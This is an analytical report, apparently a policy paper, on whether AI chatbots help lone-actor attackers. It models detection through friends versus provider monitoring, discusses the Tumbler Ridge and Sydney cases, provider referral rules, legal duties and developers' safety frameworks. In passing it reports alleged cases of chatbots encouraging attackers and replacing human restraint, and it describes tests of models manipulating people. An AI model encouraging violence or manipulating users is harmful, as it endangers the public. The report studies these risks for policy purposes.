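No one except the attackers died in these five cases, so they don't support the idea that access to a chatbot makes an amateur deadly. But they are not a random sample, and Tech Against Terrorism links its wider set of cases to more than 70 deaths, so they don't show that AI gives bad help either.

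### What a fair test needs

To find out whether AI makes a difference, researchers would have to start from a list of attackers compiled without regard to AI use. For the United States, they could use the incidents in ISD's annual review. They would record whether each attacker used AI, did not use it, or might have used it. They would often need to ask investigators, because a news story may not mention AI even if the attacker used it.

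They would also need to know how common chatbots were among similar people in the same year. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of Americans of the attackers' age and sex used one regularly. If each of ISD's 74 incidents had one perpetrator, about 30 of the perpetrators would be regular chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

The comparison should then be between attackers of similar age, ideology and experience who attempted similar attacks. Otherwise, the result could be wrong in either direction. Attackers who use AI may be younger than the rest, and if teenagers are worse at planning, AI would look useless even if it helped. Or they may be the kind of people who research everything and would have planned better even without AI, in which case AI would look more helpful than it was.

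Such data should look different depending on whether AI replaces people, adds to them or replaces a search engine. If AI replaces people, attackers who use it should have fewer human helpers than similar attackers who don't, but at least as much advice and encouragement. If AI adds to people, the AI users should have about as many human helpers as the others and more help in total. If AI replaces a search engine, they should also have about as many human helpers, but should have done fewer searches and read fewer manuals.

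The first pattern could also appear because isolated people turn to chatbots, so it matters whether an attacker's friends drifted away before or after he began confiding in an AI. Of the five attackers here, only Chail has reasonably firm dates for both his intent and his AI use.

| Case | First sign of intent | First relevant AI use on record | Attack | AI's main role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | Early 2021 | 2 December 2021 | 25 December 2021 | Replaced missing company |
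| Las Vegas | Unknown | Days before the attack | 1 January 2025 | Replaced a search engine |
| Palm Springs | Unknown | 22 January 2025 | 17 May 2025 | Added to a friend's help |
| Pirkkala | About November 2024, going by the manifesto | Unknown | 20 May 2025 | Probably replaced a search engine |
| Gavalas | After he began talking to Gemini, as alleged | August 2025, as alleged | Abandoned in September 2025 | Replaced people, if the allegations are true |

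AI use is easier to date than intent because chat logs have exact times. The relevant date is the first conversation about the grievance or the attack, since many people will have used the same app for homework years earlier. Intent is harder to date because attackers misremember and sometimes change their accounts of the past. An early purchase or job application is better evidence than a later confession, although attackers sometimes acquire the means before they form the intent.

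There are probably too few cases at present to judge from the record how much AI helps attackers. If six of twelve plots involving AI had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%, which is compatible with AI helping attackers a great deal or hindering them. More cases will come, and researchers could agree now on what to record about each one.

Even a good comparison would have the same gap as the older datasets, since it would miss anyone whom a chatbot talked out of an attack early on. If Chail had decided against the attack at home on 11 December, there would have been no court case and no public record of what the chatbot told him.

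## How confiding in a model changes the chance of being caught

Chail told a chatbot about his plan weeks before he told his sister, who could have called the police. If an attacker confides in a chatbot instead of such a person, that chance to stop the attack may be lost unless the chatbot's provider reports the plan.

### How often attackers give themselves away

Researchers call it leakage when an attacker reveals to other people, deliberately or not, extremist views, an intention to attack or actual plans. In the sample of 55 that Schuurman and colleagues studied, 86% revealed extremist convictions to family, friends, colleagues or strangers online. Fewer (58%) gave others the idea that they were involved in something suspicious and potentially violent, and only 26% revealed a specific plan, such as whom they meant to kill, which is the information that would help the police most.

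The table sets these figures beside those from two other datasets. The ranges allow for unknown cases.

| What others learned beforehand | 2018 study (55 people) | Gill, Horgan and Deckert (119) | FBI study (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist convictions | 86–93% | 79% | – |
| Suspicious and potentially violent activity | 58–65% | – | – |
| Intention to attack | 33–44% in general terms; 26–33% specifically | 64%, counting family and friends | – |
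| Details of planning or preparation | – | 58% | About 25% |

The project led by RUSI found leakage by only 46% of its attackers.

The two samples largely overlap, so differences between the attackers can't explain most of the gap between the first two columns. The coders must have counted different things. In the 2018 study, the shares of people who voiced a general intention and a specific one add up to only about 59%, and some people surely voiced both, so the combined share is lower.

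The choice of cases matters more for the other datasets. The 119 include pairs, in which each plotter knew what the other was doing. RUSI's project excluded anyone who had direct support, although these people had the most reason to talk about their plans. CNA, an American research organisation, found in 2025 that affiliated offenders leak more than unaffiliated ones, which also suggests that this exclusion lowers the measured rate of leakage. Hindsight can raise the figures, because a remark that sounded like a bad joke may be counted as leakage once the person has killed someone. The figures can also be too low, because a friend who ignored a clear warning may not tell the police about it.

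Leakage tends to start early. In the 2018 study, attackers usually revealed their convictions first and their intent later, and most preparation came after that. Only 26% took steps to keep the plot secret and 6% protected their data, so many such people would probably be just as careless with a chatbot.

Of those who revealed a specific intention, 71% did so offline. A chatbot may get people to type things they would once have said aloud, leaving a record that the provider can search.

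### What happens after somebody notices

People who notice worrying behaviour don't always report it. In 2018 the FBI published a study of 63 people who had carried out active shootings in the United States, most of whom were not terrorists. In 83% of cases someone spoke to the future attacker about the worrying behaviour, in 54% someone did nothing, and in 41% someone told the police. The figures overlap because more than one person could notice the behaviour in each case. The study leaves out anyone who was stopped before attacking, so people may report more often than 41% suggests.

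A report from the public can lead to an arrest before anyone is hurt. In January 2026, Queensland police arrested a 24-year-old former robotics engineer after someone reported him to the tip line Crime Stoppers. According to Information Age's *Robotics engineer wanted cybernetic government*, he allegedly planned firebombings and tried to recruit dozens of people to overthrow the government. A court heard that he frequented a private Facebook Messenger group, so he had an audience that someone using only a chatbot would lack.

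The police can't or don't always act on what they know. Of the 55 attackers, 49% had contact with the authorities while planning and preparing, often over unrelated offences, and the authorities already suspected 27% of involvement in terrorism. Some of that 27% are presumably among the quarter of the sample whom the police arrested in time.

### Two chains and a break-even condition

Detection through people takes three steps. The attacker tells or shows somebody something alarming (with probability *t*), somebody reports it (*r*), and the police act in time (*a*). Detection through a provider takes four. The attacker tells the model (*m*), the provider's systems flag the conversation (*f*), staff refer it to the police (*s*), and the police act in time (*b*). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chances of detection are:

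People: *H* = *t* × *r* × *a*

Provider: *M* = *m* × *f* × *s* × *b*

If the attacker confides only in the chatbot, he is as likely to be caught as if he had confided in people when *M* equals *H*. If he is as open with the chatbot as he would have been with people, and the police respond equally well to reports from the provider and from people, then *M* equals *H* when the provider flags and refers him as often as somebody would have reported him.

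Most people who use a chatbot would still tell other people something. Let *H₀* be the chance of detection through people without the chatbot, and *H₁* the chance once he has started using it. If the two chains work independently, his total chance of being caught with the chatbot is 1 − (1 − *H₁*)(1 − *M*). Setting this equal to *H₀* gives the general break-even condition:

*M* = (*H₀* − *H₁*) / (1 − *H₁*)

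In this example, only the value of *t*, 58% from the 2018 study, is a research finding. The other inputs are assumptions. If somebody reports 40% of the time and the police then act in time in half of cases, the chance of detection through people is 11.6%. If 80% of attackers tell the model something comparable, the system flags half of them, staff refer a fifth of those, and the police again act in time in half of cases, the chance of detection through the provider is 4%.

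| Situation | Through people | Through the provider | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 11.6% | – | 11.6% |
| Chatbot, and he still tells people as much | 11.6% | 4% | 15.1% |
| Chatbot, and he tells people half as often | 5.8% | 4% | 9.6% |
| Chatbot, and he tells people nothing | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Model on his own computer, and he tells people half as often | 5.8% | 0% | 5.8% |

This attacker is therefore easier to catch if the chatbot adds to his human company, and harder to catch if it replaces that company. In the third row, the provider would need a 6.2% chance of catching him to keep his overall chance of being caught the same. To reach that, staff would have to refer about 31% of the attackers whom the system flags, instead of 20%.

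The result also depends on how many people would have known. If three people know and each has an independent 15% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 39%. A withdrawn attacker who would never have told anyone has an *H₀* near zero, so almost any monitoring by a provider makes him more likely to be caught. The chance of being caught falls most for someone with several disapproving friends who stops talking to them.

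The formula treats the chains as independent, which they probably aren't, because a person who is discreet with friends is likely to be discreet with a chatbot too. It also covers only the chance of being caught. In the FBI study, people most often spoke to the attacker directly, and a conversation that changes his mind prevents the attack without police involvement. A chatbot can also argue with him, but it can't visit him in person.

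### The false-alarm problem

When very few users are planning attacks, even a very good detector can flag mostly innocent people, a problem that a friend hardly faces. Suppose a provider has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning attacks, and its detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 planners and about a million other people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

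For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example. A friend has a much easier task because he judges one person he knows and can tell whether that person always talks this way.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. At five minutes each, a million flags would keep about 50 people busy for a year. If the detector makes that many mistakes every month, the provider needs about 600 reviewers. If the reviewers keep 80% of the planners and dismiss 99% of the others, about 790 planners and 10,000 other people would remain, or one planner in every 14 cases. A second review of the same quality would leave roughly 630 planners and 100 others.

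That looks manageable only if the second reviewers make different mistakes from the first. But both would read the same text, and a man who is venting can write much the same thing as a man who means it. Each review also misses some of the real planners, over a third of them in this example. More information about the person, such as whether he has recently bought a weapon, would help more than another reading of the chat, but the police are more likely to have it than the provider.

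### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Brandon Sun's *‘Horrifying’* (2026) reports that five of them were pupils at the local secondary school. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* adds that the attacker wounded 27 others and then died by suicide. Whether or not the attack was terrorism, it is the best-known case of a provider seeing warning signs and not passing them on.

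OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. About a dozen employees had discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, but the company decided not to. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the bar for a referral, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after it learned of the attack.

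The process therefore failed at the third step, after the hard work of finding the account among millions. The word "imminent" seems to have been part of the problem, since the attack was about eight months away and few people would call that imminent. Yet leakage typically begins months or years before an attack, so a strict test of imminence excludes much of the period in which a warning could help.

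The ban stopped the attacker from using that account, but it also made detection harder, because OpenAI could no longer follow those conversations and nobody else learned the reason for the ban. There were other signs, including some on the gaming platform Roblox, but a person who saw only one set of them had less reason for alarm.

It isn't clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Gadget Review reports that police had already seized firearms from the attacker over mental health concerns, and that the weapons used in the attack included one of unknown origin. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to look again, or they might have only added it to an existing file. We also don't know how many similar accounts that OpenAI banned that month belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, a rule that led OpenAI to report this attacker would also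 have sent police thousands of other names.

The conversations themselves remain in dispute. Mother Jones published what it said were some of them in September 2026, but the Brandon Sun points out that it did not disclose its sources. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*).

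### The Sydney arrest

Eight months after Tumbler Ridge, a conversation with a chatbot did reach the police. On 18 October 2026, officers in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude that he would go to a nearby shopping centre and shoot up a childcare centre. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that Interpol had flagged the conversations. The man had also mentioned one of the men accused of the Bondi Beach attack, which killed 15 people in December 2025.

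Prosecutors told the court that the man's chats showed what he was thinking and that he intended to start murdering people. His lawyer said there was "no weight behind" the words, and that he had tried to get help from Claude with an ear infection and had lost his temper under stress. He had no criminal record. The court remanded him in custody for a mental health assessment.

Nobody has explained publicly how the conversations reached Interpol. 凤凰网's *悉尼一男子告诉Claude“自己想枪击托儿所”，被警方逮捕* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Sydney Morning Herald*, says it is unclear whether Anthropic supplied them. It is therefore too early to call this a successful referral by Anthropic, although that is an obvious possibility.

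It is also unclear whether the police stopped an attack or arrested a man for an outburst. The Sydney man is charged over his messages, with using a carriage service (here, the internet) to menace, harass or offend, whereas the man arrested in Queensland was charged with preparing or planning terrorist acts. The reports on the Sydney case don't mention a weapon or a visit to the site, and evidence of either would make it more likely that he was planning an attack. Given what he is alleged to have written, the police could hardly have waited to see whether he would carry one out.

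### What providers refer, and how often

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's review process. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

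The new wording is somewhat broader than the threshold OpenAI cited after Tumbler Ridge, because the harm no longer has to be serious and physical. OpenAI also says a user need not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. It isn't obvious how staff can judge a risk imminent when the user hasn't mentioned timing, so a lot must depend on their discretion.

The sources for this report give only an outline of Anthropic's position. Singh, citing the *Herald*, says that the company may share user data with law enforcement agencies in certain emergencies.

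OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how many it had made before July. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news stories as support.

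Neither story is about terrorism. One concerns cyberstalking in Florida, and the other a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have been arrested around 20 June, and OpenAI's referral came before the quarter it was meant to illustrate. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies might show whether he was joking or whether the model had encouraged him.

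Police also ask OpenAI for data in emergencies, but much less often than OpenAI contacts them. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. One would expect this if police seldom know that a suspect has been confiding in a chatbot.

Staffing may limit referrals as much as policy does. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. In the formula, a flag that nobody reads in time adds nothing to the chance of being caught.

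OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Outsiders would need to know what the police found after each referral to estimate the false-alarm rate. They could estimate how many dangerous people OpenAI misses only if they knew what happened to the users it banned but did not report.

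### Legal duties

Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with other services in mind, and being allowed to warn the police is very different from being required to.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows but does not oblige providers of covered services to give the authorities the contents of messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Federal law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The comparison with two violence referrals a day is imperfect, because software can check images against a list of known ones and no such list exists for violent intentions, but it gives some idea of how many reports a legal duty can produce.

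Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, also lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. It would have allowed a warning about the Tumbler Ridge account if the danger qualified as an emergency, which again depends on whether it was imminent.

The British rule is stricter but narrower. Section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to fail, without reasonable excuse, to disclose information that a person knows or believes might materially help prevent an act of terrorism. If only software has flagged a conversation, presumably nobody has the required knowledge or belief, but a human reviewer who read a plan might have to report it. The section doesn't cover violence without a terrorist purpose, so it wouldn't apply to many school shootings.

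The European Union's Digital Services Act has the broadest wording of the four. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen, and the threat need not be imminent. However, the article applies to services that store information for their users, and it is debatable whether a chatbot used for private conversation is such a service. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, so it evidently accepts that the act covers at least some of its services.

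Courts in California may require more of AI companies than the statutes do. Families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting had sued OpenAI there by July 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). British Columbia and the local school board followed in September with eight claims against the company and Altman. The central claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

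The best-known precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. Therapists know their patients and are trained to judge the danger, while a provider has neither advantage with most of its users. The argument for a duty is stronger, though, once the provider's own staff have read the messages and some have asked to call the police.

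I think a duty to report every worrying conversation would be a mistake. A company that could be sued for each missed attacker, but not for a false alarm, would pass its flags to the police with little review. A duty limited to cases in which trained reviewers have found a credible danger, imminent or not, would fit Tumbler Ridge better. But it would give companies a reason to avoid reviewing conversations, so it would need a minimum standard of review.

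### The privacy objection

The main objection is that a provider has to scan the conversations of huge numbers of innocent people to find a few dangerous ones. People tell chatbots about illness, sex and despair, often believing that nobody else will read it. The man arrested in Sydney thought his conversations were private, according to his lawyer. A visit from armed police could seriously harm someone in a mental health crisis. The false-alarm calculation suggests that many people would get such visits if providers freely passed flagged conversations to the police.

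*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. A company that allows this would be inconsistent if it cited confidentiality as its reason for ignoring a murder plan. But users could just as reasonably ask it to stop reading their prompts altogether, whether to improve models or to find such plans.

A better reply is that confiding in a person doesn't guarantee secrecy either. A friend may go to the police, and most people think a friend should if the threat is serious. On this view, a referral restores a risk that the attacker would have run by confiding in a person instead.

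A provider differs from a friend, though, because a friend knows only what one person chose to tell them, while a provider may hold years of conversations. The provider also operates in many countries, and some governments define extremism broadly enough to include peaceful opponents. Once there is a system for finding and reporting dangerous users, those governments will want to use it. This seems to me a stronger reason for a narrow reporting threshold than the privacy of the few users who are planning violence.

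Monitoring can also become less effective if users learn that providers refer them to the police, because some planners will then say less or move to a model on their own computer. In the worked example, halving the share who tell the model would halve the provider's chance of catching an attacker, from 4% to 2%. The record of careless attackers suggests that many would keep talking. But people who are merely angry or ill might also leave, and they would lose a chatbot that might have argued against violence.

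Besides calling the police, a company could alert someone the user knows. In April OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults name someone for the company to notify when they may need support. OpenAI presented it as a way to help users, not to detect attackers, but something similar could involve a friend or relative when a user has confided only in the model. It wouldn't help if the user had nobody to name, or named nobody because he didn't want to be stopped.

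## Building the result into a threat model

The chance of being caught is only one factor in whether someone completes an attack. To compare a change in that chance with the effect of better advice or more encouragement, the same threat model has to include all three and estimate how many completed attacks result from each change.

### The steps as a chain

The expected number of completed attacks in a given period is

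*A* = *N* × *i* × *c* × *e* × *k*

Here *N* is the number of people with a violent grievance, *i* is the chance that one of them forms an intention to attack, *c* is the chance of gaining enough capability to try, *e* is the chance of escaping detection, and *k* is the chance of completing the attack. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people have a violent grievance. One in 200 of them, or 500 people, form an intention to attack, and a fifth of those, or 100 people, gain enough capability to try. The police catch 55 of these plotters in time, and 30 of the other 45 complete their attacks.

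The six functions enter the chain at different steps, and at each step AI could make an attack more likely or less likely.

| Function | Steps it affects | How AI could lead to more attacks | How AI could lead to fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and justification | Intention | Agrees with the grievance | Argues against violence |
| Belonging and status | Intention, detection | Keeps someone company without comrades who might inform on him | Meets a need that would have drawn him to a radical group |
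| Planning help | Capability, completion | Corrects mistakes | Gives wrong advice, or tempts him into too ambitious a plan |
| Skills | Capability, completion | Explains and troubleshoots | Makes him overconfident |
| Material help | Capability, detection | Makes buying easier | Creates a record of purchases |
| Restraint | Intention, detection | Takes the place of a friend who would have objected or reported him | Provider refers him to the police |

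Suppose AI raises *i* and *c* by 10% each and *k* by 5%. Completed attacks would then rise by 27%, from 30 to 38. If using AI also makes plotters a fifth less likely to escape detection, the total falls back to 30.5, almost what it was without AI. If it makes them a fifth more likely to escape, the total rises to nearly 46.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes a similar trade-off for terrorist organisations. AI lets less-trained members do things that used to require experts, but extensive experimentation exposes a group to infiltration and surveillance.

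Multiplying the average success rates for each step can mislead when the same people do well at several steps. Careful plotters are probably both more capable and harder to catch. If AI mainly helps them, it will add more attacks than the averages suggest, so an analyst with enough data should do the calculation separately for each type of attacker.

### A hundred plotters

In the research behind *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers*, 30% of lone attackers and 40% of people in pairs carried out their plans. If AI made each of the 100 lone plotters in the example as effective as someone in a pair, the number who carried out their plans would rise by a third, from 30 to 40.

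This assumes that every plotter uses AI, that AI does everything a partner does, and that having a partner explains the whole difference between pairs and lone attackers, so it isn't a forecast. There may be no difference, since the 95% interval runs from pairs doing 15 points worse than lone attackers to 36 points better.

The 40% completion rate isn't a strict ceiling either. Partners can give plots away, which lowers that rate, and using a chatbot doesn't add another person who could do so. A chatbot may also know more than a typical accomplice. AI could also increase the number of plotters or make completed attacks deadlier, and a completion rate measures neither.

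Detection sets a firmer limit. If the police catch 55 of the 100, better advice can't raise completions above 45 unless it also helps plotters avoid being caught.

### Which assumption matters most

Some plotters won't use AI, and others will get little from it that they didn't already have. Let *u* be the share who use AI for their plot, and *v* the overlap, meaning the share of its possible help that they would have had anyway from people, a search engine or their own knowledge. If detection stays the same, the number of completed attacks is

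30 + 10 × *u* × (1 − *v*)

With both at 50%, the total is 32.5, so AI adds 2.5 attacks instead of ten. The table changes one assumption at a time from that starting point.

| Assumption | Range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plotters who use AI | 20% to 80% | 31 to 34 |
| Overlap with help they already had | 80% to 20% | 31 to 34 |
| AI users' chance of being caught (55% without AI) | 65% to 45% | 28.6 to 36.4 |

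The chance of detection affects the result most, even though it has the narrowest range. A change in detection affects every AI user, including those who would have succeeded without help, while advice changes the outcome only for the few plotters who would otherwise have failed. An increase in the users' chance of being caught from 55% to a little over 61% would cancel out the whole benefit of the advice.

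The result depends partly on the ranges used. In the earlier example about confiding in a chatbot, the chance of being caught fell by up to about 8 points or rose by up to about 4. Those limits give 31 to 35.5 attacks, still a wider range than the share or the overlap gives.

More than one assumption can also be wrong at once. With 80% of plotters using AI, the model gives 43 completed attacks if AI's help has a 20% overlap with help they already had and their chance of being caught falls to 45%. It gives 26 if the overlap is 80% and the chance of being caught is 65%. So AI might not increase the number of attacks.

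Little is known about the share of plotters who use AI. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the tendency to portray extremists as quick and skilful adopters of new technology, which is a reason not to assume that every plotter who uses AI uses it well. The 2018 study is a partial guide to the overlap. Between 29% and 45% of its attackers had practical help from people, but many others could have found much of the same information online, so the overlap may be well above 45%.

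These totals assume 100 plotters. If encouragement from chatbots raised the number to 110, the starting total of 32.5 would rise to about 36. If chatbots dissuaded ten of the 100, it would fall to about 29. A 10% change in intention therefore affects the total more than large changes in the share of users or the overlap. Nobody has measured how chatbots affect intention in people close to violence, so the 10% is a guess.

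### Frequent attacks with simple weapons

If most would-be attackers can already complete a step, help with that step can't add many more. For example, if 90% of the people who want to attack with a simple weapon can get one and use it, perfect advice would increase the number of capable attackers by at most a ninth. Very few aggrieved people ever form an intention to attack, so the number who do could double or halve. For these attacks, motivation and detection probably matter more than technical help.

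The defence analyst Ryan Brobst disagrees about technical help in *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion piece for Breaking Defense. He argues that incompetence and poor logistics cause many attacks to fail, and that AI could overcome both. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the far deadlier one in Oklahoma City, and the San Bernardino shooting with the 2015 Paris attacks. He attributes the differences in deaths largely to knowledge, planning and logistics.

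But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of information. The article mentions the Oklahoma City bombers' military training, and Terry Nichols also gave McVeigh material help. Islamic State sent a team to Paris, while a married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack. A chatbot could have given the weaker attackers more information, but not an army career or several armed comrades.

The argument is stronger for conventional attacks that need some technical skill, because advice can help more with those. Advice may also lead an attacker to try something harder, so an analyst should estimate deaths per completed attack separately from the chance of completion.

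### Rare attempts at mass casualties

Few lone attackers have sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes three databases that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, built from public sources.

One database covers 541 people who pursued or used such weapons between 1932 and 2024. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 were ordinary criminals, only 27 had a recorded ideological motive, and 21 had unknown motives. The database therefore includes between 27 and 48 ideological lone actors over more than 90 years. The real number is higher, because the database excludes people the researchers couldn't identify and probably underrepresents countries with less open courts than the United States.

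The data on skills are poor. At least 105 of the 541 people had some university education, but the education level of 393 is unknown, so the share could be anywhere from 19% to 92%. Binder nevertheless concludes that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

Twelve people acting alone each killed five or more, 203 in total. All twelve were criminals without an ideological motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Someone without a degree can therefore kill several people with such weapons. But these attackers killed an average of 17 people each, far fewer than would die in the catastrophes that AI developers have in mind.

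Another database covers 593 plots and attacks since 1990, most of them ideological. Of these, 284 led to an attack or an attempted one, causing 546 known deaths, or fewer than two each on average. Only 28 of the 284 involved biological agents. In the database, every biological attack attempted since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that is made by a living thing but can't spread from person to person.

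Physical obstacles help explain this record. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, points out that attackers still need the agent itself, practical knowledge and a way to deliver it. She cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving one toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the attackers generally made only crude preparations. In a plot that Indian police broke up in November 2025, a trained doctor allegedly had a chatbot, two accomplices and a handler from an Islamic State affiliate, but he had still not produced a usable weapon when he was arrested.

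This kind of attack therefore requires both skill and materials. Suppose that 5% of the people who want to make such a weapon could learn the skills, and that 2% of those could get the materials. Only one in a thousand would then have both. An AI that quadrupled the share with the skills would raise this to four in a thousand. If it gave everyone the skills, the share with both would still be only 2%, because the rest couldn't get the materials. Judging by the novice trials, the models tested could not even quadruple practical skill.

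Encouragement could become more important here too. Few lone ideologues have tried to kill on this scale, so if the practical barriers fell, the main limit would be the number of people willing to do it.

Of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, 12 led to a later conventional plot. A safeguard that makes someone give up on a chemical weapon may therefore save many lives, but the police may still need to find that person to prevent a conventional attack.

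### Quantitative models of AI risk

Risk analysts have started to build similar chains for other uses of AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through every step, and the damage from a successful attack.

They first estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, then ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a test. The experts give a best guess and a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible damage. The researchers have also tried using language models to make the estimates, because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

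Murray and colleagues argue that developers' frameworks measure what models can do but not the resulting risk. They contrast this with American aviation rules, under which the most serious failures must happen less than once per billion flight hours. No comparable figure exists for attacks that AI makes possible.

The method was developed mainly for cyberattacks. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), divides uplift into a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to hit more valuable or better-defended targets. The same division would work for lone attackers, and it would keep analysts from treating a higher completion rate as the whole effect.

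Intention is harder to fit into the model. An analyst could include it in the number of attackers, but a score on a technical test doesn't help much in estimating how many people will want to attack. The method also doesn't cover diffuse risks that build up through a series of social changes. The gradual loss of friends who might have objected to an attack may be closer to that kind of risk than to a cyberattack.

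Murray and colleagues cite estimates by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti of how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make certain pathogens. These estimates turn a possible trial result into a risk, but they still depend on how many of those people would want to cause an epidemic and could get what they needed.

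### What the developers' frameworks cover

The three leading American developers publish frameworks for the most serious risks. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from Google DeepMind.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, a well-resourced team | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Attackers with low to medium resources |
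| Scale of harm | Catastrophic | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Severe, with a lower CBRN level for "significant" harm |
| Compared with | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory; mostly about influence campaigns and elections | Exploratory threshold for changing beliefs and behaviour, at severe scale |

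For weapons, all three developers ask mainly about technical uplift. Two of them come close to asking whether AI replaces a person. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's examples of help to a novice include information similar to what a subject expert would give in person. Both therefore already consider substitution, but only for skills and only for the worst weapons.

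None of the frameworks has a threshold for encouraging one person to commit a conventional attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, and manipulation isn't one of them. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better defence against manipulation than testing beforehand. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so its approach may change.

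Google is closest to measuring encouragement. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments in which researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to either material without AI or a model, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. The model may or may not have instructions to steer people. The experiments test both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. A similar experiment could measure how a chatbot responds to anger or a grievance.

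None of the three developers treats terrorism as a separate risk in its main framework, though all three prohibit terrorist use. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) finds that OpenAI also tests models for extremist content and that Anthropic has used extremism as a test scenario.

### Whether to add the social functions

The threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident leaves out harm that accumulates across smaller incidents. At Ramón Spaaij's average of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor incident, about 81 incidents would kill 50 people, even if none of them came near the threshold. The four risk areas in OpenAI's governance framework also leave out some attacks above the threshold. Breivik and McVeigh each killed more than 50 people, but they used conventional weapons, which aren't among those areas.

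Breaking Defense argues that developers should consider both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be, and give conventional attacks about as much weight as CBRN ones. Heath wants regular tests for terrorist misuse and a system for sharing what companies learn. His company works on turning such tests into governance, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make it wrong. The case for including encouragement in a threat model is that it affects the start of the chain, so a change there carries through to every later step.

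Developers also have good reasons to limit these frameworks to catastrophic harm. In the example, AI added 2.5 completed attacks, or about 1.6 deaths at Spaaij's average. A one-in-6,500 chance of an attack that killed 10,000 people would add about as many expected deaths. A team that spent all its time on common attacks could easily neglect rarer, much worse ones.

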